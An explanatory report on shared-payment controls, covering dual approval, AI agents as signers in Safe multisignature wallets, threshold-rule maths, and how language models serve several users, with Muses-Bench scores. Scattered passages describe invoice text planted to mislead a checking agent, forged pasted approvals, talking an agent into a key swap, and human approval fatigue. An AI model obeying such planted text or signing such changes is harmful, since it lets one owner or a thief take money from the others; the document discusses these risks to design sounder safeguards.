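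An agent may also make the human check worse. It can enter payments far faster than people can review them and attach a fluent explanation of why each one is correct. Reading that explanation first can make it harder for a manager to check the payment independently, as when a nurse hears the name of a drug before checking it. She should see the original invoice and the supplier's stored account details before the agent's summary, if she sees the summary at all. If she approves the payment without reading any of this, that is a problem of consent as well as design.

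### When an AI agent is the checker

Agents look more promising as checkers. Choice argued that BancorpSouth should have had a person check every wire for signs of fraud. The bank replied that it handled tens of thousands of wires, and Wollman agreed that its staff couldn't be expected to remember the business of each of 400,000 customers. An AI model could compare every payment with the customer's line of business and past payments, and would have had a good chance of flagging an escrow company's $440,000 equipment purchase in Cyprus. Courts judge a procedure partly by what similar banks and customers generally use, so if most banks come to screen wires this way, a bank that doesn't may find it harder to show that its procedures are reasonable.

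A checking agent has its own weaknesses. A thief can put text in an invoice to mislead the model, and if the same model enters and checks payments, the same text may mislead it both times. The person who enters a payment must also be unable to instruct the checker, or he could tell it to approve. People who know that an agent has already checked a payment may well make less effort themselves, as the nurses did.

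The safest arrangement is to let the agent stop a payment but not release one. A person still has to approve each payment, so if the agent is fooled, the firm is no worse off than under ordinary dual control, provided that person stays attentive. The agent will raise some false alarms, each of which delays a rightful payment until somebody clears it.

### Why the same rule works differently for co-owners

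Maya and Tom could copy the mechanism exactly. Tom would enter the £20,000 payment, and the agent would keep it pending until Maya released it. That would protect both of them from a thief with one stolen password and might catch a mistyped account number, but their dispute isn't about either of those problems.

The two users in a company are both supposed to want the company to pay the right amount to the right supplier. When the second user refuses to approve a payment, she is usually pointing out a possible mistake. The first user can correct it or produce the missing invoice, and if they still disagree, a manager decides. The second user has no claim to the money and normally gains nothing by blocking the payment.

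Maya may agree that every detail of Tom's payment is correct and still refuse it because she thinks the money is hers. Better paperwork won't change her mind, and the couple have no manager to settle the dispute. She also stands to gain from refusing, whether she gets the car or just keeps the money where it is.

Two employees who both approve a payment may be stealing from their employer together, so companies also use audits and rotate staff. If Maya and Tom both freely approve a payment from savings that belong only to them, they are normally not stealing from anyone. A couple mainly has to plan for one partner refusing a payment.

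## Multisignature wallets with an AI agent as one signer

A multisignature wallet would give Maya and Tom an account that software can operate and that pays only when both of them agree, which they would struggle to get from a British bank. The money has to be cryptocurrency. Suppose the couple exchange their £60,000 for digital tokens that track the pound and put them in a wallet from Safe, one of the main suppliers. Safe's wallets work on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which can run programs as well as record payments.

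### How the wallet decides whether to pay

An ordinary cryptocurrency wallet has one private key, a long secret number that the holder keeps on a phone or a small device. Anyone who has the key can spend the money. A multisignature wallet is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the money and stores a list of signers and a threshold, the number of signatures a payment needs. Each signer has a private key, but the wallet has none of its own. Safe's *What is a multisig wallet* (2026) compares this to a joint bank account that pays only if enough co-signers approve. If Maya and Tom were the only signers and both had to sign, they would have a 2-of-2 wallet. Safe's documentation calls signers "owners", but a signer could be an accountant or an AI agent with no claim to the money.

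To pay his builder, Tom enters the payee and the amount. His software turns the details into a hash, a short string of characters that would be different if anyone changed a single digit. He signs the hash with his key and adds the payment to a queue on Safe's servers. Nothing has happened on the blockchain yet. Maya opens the queue, reads the payment and signs the same hash with her own key. Anyone can then submit the payment and both signatures to the contract.

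The contract checks everything again before it pays. According to Safe, it recalculates the hash, confirms that each signer is on the current list, tests each signature and counts them. If any check fails, the money stays in the wallet. *Safe*, the contract's code published by George and Meissner, makes the hash cover the payee, the amount, the wallet and a serial number that only one payment can use. Maya's signature on a £20,000 payment to the builder therefore can't be used to release £21,000, pay someone else or make the same payment twice. The code also rejects two signatures from one key.

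Signatures are hard to withdraw. Suppose Maya proposes a payment of £5,000 to Tom, signs it and then changes her mind. She can delete it from the queue, but Safe's *Reject and Delete Transactions* warns that in a 2-of-2 wallet the other signer may already have copied her signature and can add his own later. Safe's *Why do I need to pay for cancelling a transaction?* explains that the only sure way to cancel is to carry out another transaction with the same serial number. That needs a full set of signatures, so Maya can't cancel without Tom. If they both still want the £900 boiler, paying for it under that number would cancel the £5,000 payment.

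### Safe's set-up for an agent

Safe's guide *Human approval for AI agent actions* explains how to make an agent one of a wallet's signers. The agent proposes payments, and people approve them. The guide recommends a threshold of 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7. Because the agent has only one key, a thief who tricks it still needs approval from at least one person in a 2-of-3 wallet, two in a 3-of-5 wallet and four in a 5-of-7 wallet. The threshold is lower than the number of signers so that one lost key doesn't lock up the money.

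The guide warns that collecting the approvals can take minutes or hours, but people may need longer. *Multisig SOP*, a set of operating rules, gives signers 48 hours to review an ordinary request and 24 in an emergency. Safe rates human approval as the most secure of its four set-ups for agents, but not the fastest.

Safe's *Multi-Agent Setup* describes one of the faster setups, a 2-of-4 wallet with two agents and two people as signers. Any two signers can approve a payment, so the agents can pay without either person's approval. The sample code has a comment where the second agent could check the payment, but no check, and the next line carries out the payment.

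By contrast, Anchorage Digital, which holds cryptocurrency for institutions, advises its customers to "never let an agent approve" withdrawals and external transfers, which need approval from a quorum.

### The agent as tie-breaker

Safe's advice protects the signers from their agent. One honest human is enough for that, but Maya also needs protection from Tom.

If Maya, Tom and the agent each hold one key to a 2-of-3 wallet, any two of them can make a payment. The couple don't need the agent's signature when they agree, but when they disagree, the agent decides whether the payment goes through. If it signs whatever either of them asks for, the wallet works like an either-to-sign account. If it signs only when neither objects, either of them can stop the other's payment, provided they hear about it in time. If it signs when it thinks a transfer is rightful, it is judging their dispute.

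The agent may sign a payment before anyone tells it about a dispute. In Safe's sample code, the agent signs each payment when proposing it. If Tom asks it to draft a payment to his builder, the draft already has one of the two signatures it needs, and Tom can add the other without asking Maya.

The agent is also badly placed to judge. Tom could show it a written agreement about the £20,000 and leave out a later email that cancelled it. If the agent refuses, he can try other explanations, and only one has to work.

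*BIP 11* (bips.dev), a Bitcoin proposal from 2011, describes using a third key to settle disputes. In its example, a buyer, a seller and a "trusted dispute agent" each hold a key, and any two of them can release the money. The buyer and seller have chosen the third keyholder to resolve their disputes, whereas Maya and Tom gave their AI agent a key so that it could pay the bills.

### Other ways to hand out the keys

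The couple could distribute the keys differently.

| Wallet | Can Tom pay without Maya? | The agent's power | If one key is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3: Maya, Tom, agent | Yes, if the agent signs | Decides disputes | The other two can pay |
| 2-of-2: Maya, Tom | No | Drafts payments | The money is stuck |
| 3-of-3: Maya, Tom, agent | No | Can block any payment | The money is stuck |
| 2-of-3: Maya, Tom, accountant | Yes, if the accountant signs | Drafts payments | The other two can pay |

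The 3-of-3 wallet lets the agent stop a payment but not release one on its own, which is the safest role for a checking agent in a company. Gnosis' *Safe Watch Agent* (2025) presents a fraud detector for a similar role. It joins a Safe wallet as a signer, watches the queue, and can sign or reject payments but never start one. Gnosis says its rejections block malicious payments. But a rejection in a Safe wallet is itself a transaction that needs enough signatures, so the detector can stop a payment only if the other signers can't reach the threshold without it. In a 2-of-3 wallet, Maya and Tom could release the payment without the detector.

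In a 3-of-3 wallet, no two signers can spend without the third, which creates a new risk. The agent could refuse a payment that both co-owners want, and they would need its signature even to remove it from the wallet. If the company that runs the agent closed and the agent's key was lost, nobody could spend the £60,000.

An accountant as the third signer would still have the deciding vote, but could phone the other two signers before using it and would have a professional reputation to protect. Some Bitcoin trading services have also had to decide whether a third party should hold a key. Unchained reports that HodlHodl keeps the third key in each sale and helps to resolve disputes, whereas Bisq gives keys only to the buyer and seller, who can go to an arbitrator after a delay.

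Whichever of these the couple choose, the agent doesn't need a key to be useful. Safe's *Proposers* describes a role that can prepare payments and submit them once the signers have signed, but can't sign. Safe's *What is a delegate key?*, which describes the same arrangement, says the list of proposers is kept in Safe's own database, not on the blockchain. Someone who tampered with the list could put false payments in the queue, but the contract wouldn't pay them without the signatures. This is the best role for the agent when two people may fall out, because it can draft the payment to the builder and remind Maya to answer without being able to answer for her.

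### Allowances and modules

An agent is less helpful if every routine bill needs two signatures, so Safe also offers spending limits. The signers choose an address, which can belong to a bot, and set a cap for each token. Safe's *Set up and use spending limits* explains that the spender can then pay up to the cap without further signatures. The cap can apply once or reset at regular intervals. Payments above the cap need the usual approvals.

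A spending limit can enforce only part of the first line of Maya and Tom's rule table, which lets either of them approve up to £1,500 a month for listed household payees. The limit caps the amount but doesn't restrict who receives the money, so Tom could have the agent send his builder £1,500 every month unless other software checks the payee.

Maya also couldn't end the allowance alone. The old limit stays in force until the signers change it, which in a 2-of-2 wallet requires Tom's signature. Over a six-month dispute, £9,000 could leave the wallet on Tom's instructions. The couple could instead approve a one-time allowance each month, which either of them could end by not signing the next one, but then either could also hold up the household bills.

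The signers should check the agent's spending limit carefully. Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury* says its example sets a limit of 10 USDC a day (USDC is a token worth about a dollar), but the code sets it to 1 USDC. The mistake is easy to miss because the code gives the amount in millionths, as 1,000,000.

A spending limit is an example of a module, an add-on program that can make payments from the wallet under its own rules. Safe's *Modules* lists other uses, such as recurring payments and account recovery, and warns that a malicious module can take over the whole wallet. A code comment in Safe's *Module Manager* describes modules as "extensions with unlimited access to a Safe". Safe's *What is a module?* gives the example of a wallet that needs signatures from three of its five signers, but that a single administrator's key can also control through a module.

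Adding a module takes the normal number of signatures, so in a 2-of-2 wallet Tom would need Maya to sign just once. He might tell her that the module pays the mortgage. If his own key controls it and its rules set no limit, he can then take everything without her, even though the wallet still appears to require both signatures.

### Who can change the signers

Safe explains that the contract treats a change of signers or threshold like any other transaction, so it requires the same number of signatures. In the 2-of-3 wallet with the agent, Tom and the agent could replace Maya's key with a second key of Tom's. Tom would then have two of the three keys and could spend the full £60,000 alone.

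An agent that would refuse to send Tom the savings might well agree to this change, because no money moves and the request can sound routine. Tom might say that Maya has a new phone and give what he claims is her new address. *Multisig SOP* requires a signer who changes keys to confirm the new one with a signed message and a video call. An agent that relied on Tom's word would skip both steps. Human signers can miss such a change too. In 2025, thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by getting its signers to approve a change to the wallet's own program.

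The rule for making changes should therefore be at least as strict as the strictest rule for payments. In *Dappcon 2026*, Safe Labs chief executive Rumalla (2026) recommends blocking bots from changing signers, adding modules or touching reserve funds, and says delegation should be "narrow, visible, and revocable". However, a Safe wallet has only one approval threshold. Safe reports that organisations that want different thresholds for different assets use separate wallets. Maya and Tom could do the same and give the agent a key only to a small wallet for bills.

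### Lost keys and dead signers

The 2-of-2 wallet protects Maya well until she or her partner loses a key, which nobody can reset. Safe's *How To* (2026) lists a threshold equal to the number of signers as a common reason that recovery fails. The need for a backup is the best argument for giving the agent a key, but the couple can have a backup without letting the agent approve transfers.

According to Safe's *Glossary*, a signer can be another wallet, so Maya could sign through a small wallet of her own with two keys, either of which is enough. If her phone broke, she could use the spare key to replace the lost one without asking Tom, who could otherwise bargain over it. If the spare keys were added to the shared wallet instead and the threshold stayed at two, Tom could meet it alone by signing with both of his keys, because the contract doesn't check whether they belong to different people.

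Safe also lets signers name a recoverer, an outside account that can replace all of them after a delay (28 days by default). According to Safe, the signers can reject the replacement during the delay if enough of them sign to meet the threshold. This protects the couple from a dishonest recoverer, but it doesn't protect Maya from one who sides with Tom, because she can't reject the replacement without his signature. She might not find out in time either, since Safe sends no notice when the delay begins. The recoverer could instead be a third wallet that needs signatures from both Maya's sister and Tom's brother.

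A death can lock the wallet in the same way. Even if the savings pass to Tom by law when Maya dies, the contract still requires her signature, so Tom would need her device or her seed phrase, the list of words that restores a key. If she leaves the phrase in a drawer at home, he can also use it while she is alive, so it is safer with her solicitor.

People may not notice for years that they have lost a key. Prime Trust, a Nevada company that held cryptocurrency for clients, had a wallet that required physical devices and several signatures. Crypto News Australia's *Prime Trust Filing Reveals Cascade of Failures That Led To Bankruptcy Filing* reports that the company moved to a new system in 2019 but kept giving customers the old wallet's address for deposits. It discovered the problem only when a customer asked for a large withdrawal and nobody could find the engraved steel plates that opened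 the wallet. According to Kharif's *Nevada seeks to impound assets of a crypto wallet firm* (2023), Nevada alleged that the company then bought replacement cryptocurrency with other customers' money. *Multisig SOP* calls for signers who rarely use a wallet to practise every three months, which would probably have exposed the loss earlier.

A spending allowance can let money be slowly withdrawn from a locked wallet. Gnosis Pay's *Recovering Your Account After Losing Your EOA Wallet* advises customers who have lost the key behind an active payment card to spend as much as they can with the card, because anything left when the company replaces the wallet cannot be recovered. If Maya and Tom's agent had an allowance of £1,500 a month, it could empty the £60,000 wallet in 40 months.

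### What a bank can do that a wallet can't

A multisignature wallet enforces its signature rule more reliably than a bank does. A 2-of-2 wallet with no modules won't pay on one signature, whereas the bank in *Catlin* paid on one and Chase reserves the right to do the same.

Nobody can reverse a payment that meets the wallet's signing rule, even if the payment is wrong. Safe's *Multisig is the baseline* (2026) states that there is "no administrator rollback, no recovery desk, no appeal process". If Tom deceives Maya into signing, she can still sue him. Nor can anyone release stuck money without the required signatures. A court can order a bank to pay Tom his share, but with a wallet it can only order Maya to sign and punish her if she refuses. A couple who want a time limit or an arbitrator have to build it into the wallet before they fall out.

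Safe has begun to add some of the checks a bank might make. In October 2026, it launched a service in which four outside firms examine transactions for threats before they go through and lose money if they get one wrong. The service may well detect a theft, but it would have little reason to flag a payment to Tom's real builder.

The builder probably also wants to be paid in pounds, so someone has to send the tokens to an exchange and sell them. If the exchange account is in Tom's name, the wallet's rule stops protecting Maya as soon as the tokens arrive. She should treat a transfer to that account as a payment to Tom, whatever he says he will do with the money.

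## How many approvals to require

Several companies that help people store Bitcoin offer a standard 2-of-3 threshold. In *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, Ray and Saraswathi (2025) argue that owners should instead choose the threshold that minimizes the total expected loss from theft and lockouts. Approval rules for people involve the same trade-off between preventing theft and avoiding lockouts.

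### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose the agent drafts payments from invoices that arrive by email, so neither Maya nor Tom has asked for any particular payment. A payment is *bad* if none of the money's owners would want it if they knew the facts, for example because the invoice is forged, and *good* if all of them would.

An approver approves a bad payment with probability f and fails to approve a good one with probability m, perhaps because she misreads the request or never sees it. We assume for now that every approver has the same f and m, and that their mistakes are independent.

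Under a k-of-n rule, a bad payment passes if at least k of the n approvers wrongly approve it. Writing C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i people from n:

P(bad payment passes) = sum, from i = k to n, of C(n, i) × f^i × (1 − f)^(n − i)

A good payment fails if fewer than k people approve it:

P(good payment blocked) = sum, from i = 0 to k − 1, of C(n, i) × (1 − m)^i × m^(n − i)

The table uses f = 5% and m = 10%, which are only illustrative.

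| Rule | Bad payment passes | Good payment blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 10% |
| 1-of-2 | 9.75% | 1% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 27.1% |

If a payment needs two approvals instead of one, bad payments pass one-twentieth as often, but nearly twice as many good ones fail.

A 2-of-3 rule beats a single approver on both counts because it fails only when two people make the same mistake. Three people form only three pairs, so the chances are roughly 3f² (0.75%) and 3m² (3%). Engineers wire safety controllers in threes for this reason. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, an engineering text, explains that a 2-of-3 circuit tolerates one failure of either kind, dangerous or safe. Similarly, if one approver says yes to everything, a payment still needs a yes from one of the other two, and if one never answers, the other two can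 still approve it.

Two keys can also be less safe than one. *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) models keys that can be lost, leaked to a thief while the owner keeps a copy, or stolen, so that the thief can use them and the owner can't. If each key has a 1% chance of theft and no other faults, a wallet with one key fails 1% of the time. A wallet with two keys fails 1.99% of the time whether it needs one signature or both, so the owner would do better to use only one key. A wallet that needs signatures from any two of three keys fails only 0.03% of the time, and Eyal finds that this is the best use of three keys in many realistic settings.

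The table also assumes that no approver has already decided. If Tom requested the payment, his approval is certain. A 2-of-2 rule then leaves Maya as the only check, and the figures return to 5% and 10%. Under a 2-of-3 rule, Tom needs only one of the other two to agree, so 9.75% of bad payments pass, almost twice as many as with a single independent approver. As with dual control, a payment gate meant to catch mistakes shouldn't count the requester's own approval.

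### When approvers are usually wrong

The 2-of-3 rule helps only when f is below one half, because only then is the exact chance that a bad payment passes, 3f² − 2f³, smaller than f. This is a small case of a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem shows that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

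Approvers can be wrong about dangerous requests more than half the time. Users approve 97% of the commands that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks permission to run, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an Anthropic test that the software site Hyrax described, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

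With f at 86%, a 2-of-3 rule would let through 95% of bad requests, more than a single approver would, and a 2-of-2 rule would still let through 75%. People probably judge a payment to a builder better than a line of code, so these figures probably overstate the risk for Maya and Tom. Even so, how the agent asks may matter more than how many people it asks. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so they may read a plan more carefully than a single command. The agent could likewise ask the couple to approve a month's bills as one list, with anything new at the top, and ask separately only about large payments.

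### Mistakes with a shared cause

Approvers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that a secret vote stops voters from influencing one another, but their errors are still correlated if they saw the same misleading evidence. A forged invoice that convinces Maya will probably convince Tom too.

Engineers have a simple way to estimate the effect. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a shared cause that makes every component fail at once, and that the rest are independent. For a 2-of-2 rule, this gives approximately:

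P(bad payment passes) ≈ βf + ((1 − β)f)²

If a fifth of wrong approvals have a shared cause, the first term is 1% and the second is 0.16%, so about 1.2% of bad payments pass instead of 0.25%. The figure for 2-of-3 rises from 0.725% to about 1.5%, and for 3-of-3 from 0.0125% to just over 1%. As Rausand and Lundteigen note, the shared part is the same however many components have to agree. A third mandatory approver therefore adds little protection for the couple but still blocks more good payments.

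A fifth is high by engineering standards. The checklist in IEC 61508, a safety standard, gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors. But Rausand and Lundteigen list shared software, interfaces and procedures among the causes of components failing together, and two people who approve a payment in the same app share all three. A deceptive screen or a shared AI assistant can fool them both. If Maya and Tom rely on the agent's summary, and it describes one bad invoice in a hundred as genuine, that error alone produces the 1%.

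Using several AI models as checkers helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

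Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.39, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was 72.0% accurate, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. If two payment checkers each wrongly approved 5% of bad payments and their errors had this correlation, both would approve the same bad payment 2.1% of the time. Kohli's questions were hard and unrelated to invoices, so the correlation for payments could be quite different. People's errors on the same questions were less alike than the models' errors, which is a reason to keep a person among the approvers.

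The remedy, as with dual control, is to give approvers different evidence. Maya could check the plumber's original quote while Tom phones the plumber. The payment gate could hide the agent's summary and each person's answer until both have replied.

Approvers may also make less effort when others are checking, as the nurses did. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes an experiment in which two people monitoring an automated chemical plant together checked no more of its decisions than one person working alone. This makes f depend on n. If having two colleagues raised each approver's f from 5% to about 13.5%, a 2-of-3 rule would let through as many bad payments as one careful approver. Under a 2-of-2 rule, f could rise to 22% before the second approver stopped helping.

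### How long the replies take

Suppose that each approver takes an average time T to reply, that reply times are independent, and that they follow an exponential distribution. In that distribution, someone who hasn't answered yet is as likely to answer in the next hour as someone who has only just received the request. The first of n replies then arrives after T/n on average, the next takes a further T/(n − 1), and so on. The average wait for the k-th reply is:

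T × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

If all approvers are asked at once and respond independently, with exponentially distributed response times averaging T, the average wait is 1.5T for 2-of-2, 0.83T for 2-of-3 and 1.83T for 3-of-3. With an average response time of eight hours, a 2-of-2 payment waits 12 hours on average and a 2-of-3 payment 6 hours 40 minutes. The difference is much larger among the slowest payments. About 10% of 2-of-2 payments would wait more than a day, compared with 0.7% of 2-of-3 payments, because one slow approver is enough to delay a 2-of-2 payment but it takes two to delay a 2-of-3 payment.

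Real delays are probably longer. A person who has been silent for three days may be in hospital or angry, and is less likely to answer in the next hour than someone who has just picked up the phone. These averages also leave out people who never reply, who fall under m in the model.

### Choosing the rule by the size of the payment

The three results fit into one formula for the expected cost of a request:

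expected cost = p × F × S + (1 − p) × M × B + w × t

Here p is the chance that the payment is bad, and F and M are the passing and blocking rates from the table. S is the payment amount, all of which the owners lose if a bad payment passes. B is the cost of blocking a good payment, w is the cost of a day's delay, and t is the average wait in days.

Suppose 2% of payments are bad, a blocked bill costs £10 in late fees, a day's delay costs £1, and people take a day on average to reply. If either Maya or Tom can approve, a request costs about £0.60 plus 0.195% of the sum. If both must approve, it costs £3.36 plus 0.005% of the sum. The two costs are equal at about £1,450, so the couple should let either of them approve payments below that amount and require both to approve payments above it.

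They could add their accountant and use a 2-of-3 rule. If she were as reliable as they are and charged nothing, this would be the cheapest rule for payments between about £280 and £23,700. But on these figures, adding her would save them at most about £2 a payment, which is surely less than her fee.

In Ray and Saraswathi's model, the best threshold doesn't depend on the sum. They assume that owners who are locked out lose everything, as they do in a theft, so doubling the sum doubles both losses. The best threshold, as a share of all the keys, is √((b − a)/(ab)), where a and b measure how quickly the owner's and the thief's chances of having enough keys fall as the threshold rises. With a = 1 and b = 2.5, it is 0.77, or roughly 3-of-4. Their model treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent, but under the binomial formulas 4-of-6 makes both lockout and theft less likely. Their assumption about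 lockouts is realistic for a wallet with lost keys. When a bank payment fails, the money stays in the account, so the harm depends on what the payment was for.

That cost can change the answer. Suppose that blocking the £20,000 payment to Tom's builder would cost £500 because the builder would take another job. The expected cost is now about £44 if either Tom or Maya can approve the payment and £96 if both must, so by this formula the couple should let Tom pay alone. That may be reasonable if the only danger is a forged invoice, but it leaves out Maya's objection. She may simply not want Tom to have the money, whereas the formula counts every refusal as either correctly detecting a bad payment or mistakenly blocking a good one.

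### Buchanan and Tullock on unanimity

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) start with the person who loses from a decision that others want. They ask what rule a rational person would choose for a group before knowing which decisions will come up, and compare two costs.

*External costs* are what a person expects to lose when others decide against her interests. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero only when everyone must agree, because each person would then block any decision that harms her. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number of people required, and very steeply near unanimity, where each person has "a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)" and can hold out for a larger share. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

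At the other extreme, any member can act for the whole group. In their example, any resident of a town can order road repairs, and everyone pays for them through property tax. The residents order too many repairs because each of them pays only part of the bill. An either-to-sign account has the same flaw. If Tom buys a £1,000 sofa for his own flat from the joint savings he shares equally with Maya, he spends only £500 of his own money, so he may buy it even if it is worth only £600 to him.

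Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority and expect the best rule to vary with the decision. They expect people to insist on near-unanimity, despite the extra bargaining, when a decision could take away someone's property, and to accept a looser rule for more routine matters. Maya and Tom's rule table follows the same pattern.

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock argue that a payment that would leave someone worse off can still win unanimous approval if those who gain compensate those who lose. Tom could offer Maya £20,000 from the savings for her own new home. If bargaining were free and nothing he was willing to offer would satisfy her, they would conclude that his gain from the payment was no greater than her loss. But their test takes the existing property rights as given. If Maya has already received her £20,000 under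 last spring's agreement, Tom shouldn't have to buy her consent.

Their case for looser rules also depends on people not knowing which side they will be on. Someone who expects to win some votes and lose others can accept the losses in exchange for quicker decisions. That is plausible for many votes on road repairs over the years, but less so for a savings account that a single vote could empty. The need for uncertainty also strengthens the case for choosing the rule early, because once Tom has bought a flat that needs work, he and Maya both know who gains from a rule that lets either one pay alone.

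### When two owners can take from the third

A 2-of-3 rule does well in the table because everyone in the model wants the same payments to go through. Suppose instead that three sisters, Ana, Bea and Cass, inherit £60,000 in equal shares and give their agent a 2-of-3 rule. Ana and Bea can vote to take £30,000 each and leave Cass with nothing. Better invoices or more attentive approvers wouldn't prevent this, because Ana and Bea aren't making a mistake.

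The sisters might agree that the agent should never pay cash to one of them, only bills that benefit the family. Buchanan and Tullock show in *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a later chapter, that a majority can still exploit the third person through shared spending, and can waste money doing so. Ana and Bea could spend the £60,000 on repairs to their own houses, even if the repairs are worth only £50,000 to them. Each gets £25,000 of value for her £20,000 share, so both vote yes. Cass loses £20,000 while the other two gain only £10,000 between them, so £10,000 is wasted. Ana and Bea would gain from any such project worth more than £40,000 to them, because that is their combined share of the money.

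Cass might break up the alliance by offering Bea a larger share, £35,000 of repairs, and keeping £15,000 for her own house. Ana could then make Cass a better offer. The agent can learn from the votes which two sisters have reached a deal, but not who is entitled to the money.

Jury theorems don't apply to such a vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, they concern decisions that can be correct or incorrect by some outside standard, and leave aside people's rights to take part. A court could find the sisters' correct shares in the will, but Ana and Bea aren't trying to find them. In the formulas, their f is 100% for any payment that benefits them at Cass's expense, so such a payment always passes under a 2-of-3 rule, however carefully Cass checks.

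Catching errors and protecting entitlements therefore need different rules. To catch errors, the gate must require enough approvals from people who check well, but it doesn't matter which of them approve. To protect Cass's share, it must require approval from Cass or someone she has chosen to act for her, however many other people approve.

Maya and Tom could get most of the reliability of 2-of-3 without letting a third person decide between them. Each would name a deputy, say Maya's sister and Tom's brother, and a payment would need one approval from each side. If all four people have the same error rates as before and either person on a side can approve for that side, a bad payment passes 0.95% of the time (9.75% × 9.75%) and a good one fails about 2% of the time. The average wait is 0.75T, slightly shorter than under 2-of-3. A deputy should answer only when the owner hasn't, since otherwise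 Tom could ask Maya's sister to approve a payment that Maya had refused. This rule would make somewhat more good payments fail, because nobody could correct an owner's mistaken refusal.

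## How AI models handle co-owners who disagree

An approval rule protects Maya only if the system counts the approvals correctly. A payment gate does this with ordinary code. A developer could save some work by putting the couple's rule table in the AI model's instructions and having the model check whether a payment meets it. Tests published in 2026 suggest that good models would usually get this right, but not often enough for the couple to risk £60,000.

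### Two people in one user's message

A chat model reads a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, has five labels: system for OpenAI, developer for the business that built the app, user, assistant for the model itself, and tool for the output of other programs. Maya and Tom would both be labeled as user, so the label can't show which of them wrote something. To get around this, apps often put each person's name before their words and send everything to the model as a single user's message.

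*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training. Developers first train a model on sample conversations, which normally have one user and one good reply. They then ask people to choose between pairs of replies, and train the model towards replies that would score well on those preferences. The score is a single number for what users prefer on average, so it can't show that a reply helps Tom at Maya's expense.

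People already share chats with a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it began testing group chats in four countries for tasks such as planning a holiday, Asianet Newsable reported. Misjudging whose holiday plans to follow does little harm, but a similar mistake with a shared savings account can do more.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's spec gives priority to its own fixed rules, then system messages, then developer instructions, then user instructions. When two instructions at the same level contradict each other, the later one replaces the earlier one. This is sensible for one person who changes her mind, but applied literally to Maya and Tom, it means that Maya's objection cancels Tom's request, and Tom can cancel her objection by asking again. OpenAI revised the spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention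 no change to how models treat several users.

The ranking does give the developer a way to protect both Tom and Maya. If the developer's message includes an instruction such as "send nothing above the limit until both have approved", it outranks anything either of them types. Quoted text has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it some, so if Tom pastes in a message supposedly from Maya, the model shouldn't treat it as her approval. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" these aims.

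*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, distinguishes between Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Maya and Tom are both users. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritise different users and what each has authority over, for example if one is in charge of a project's design and another of its budget. With either company's models, the developer has to tell the model about the couple's approval rule. If the developer forgets to, the model has to work out what two equal owners are entitled to.

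### Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues tested how well 26 models serve several people at once. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, has three tasks.

In the first, the model receives requests from several employees, each with an authority level from 1 to 10. A chief executive might order a halt to a project that an engineer wants to continue. The model has to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out. Yang and colleagues score the choice with a measure called F1:

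F1 = 2 × (valid requests accepted) ÷ (all requests accepted + all valid requests)

If four requests are valid and the model accepts those four and one invalid request, it scores 2 × 4 ÷ (5 + 4), or 89%. A separate score, execution accuracy, measures whether the replies meet checkable requirements such as a word limit.

In the second task, the model guards confidential information, such as salaries, that only people on a list may see. Another AI model plays the users, some of whom claim authority they don't have, apply pressure or pretend to be someone else. The privacy score falls when the model reveals a secret to someone not on the list, and the utility score falls when it fails to help an authorized user.

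The third task is to arrange a meeting. In one version, people give their availability at the start, and in the other the model has to ask for it. The model succeeds if it finds a time that every required person has said they can make.

These are the scores, out of 100, of four of the strongest models tested.

| Model | Choosing requests (F1) | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
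| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

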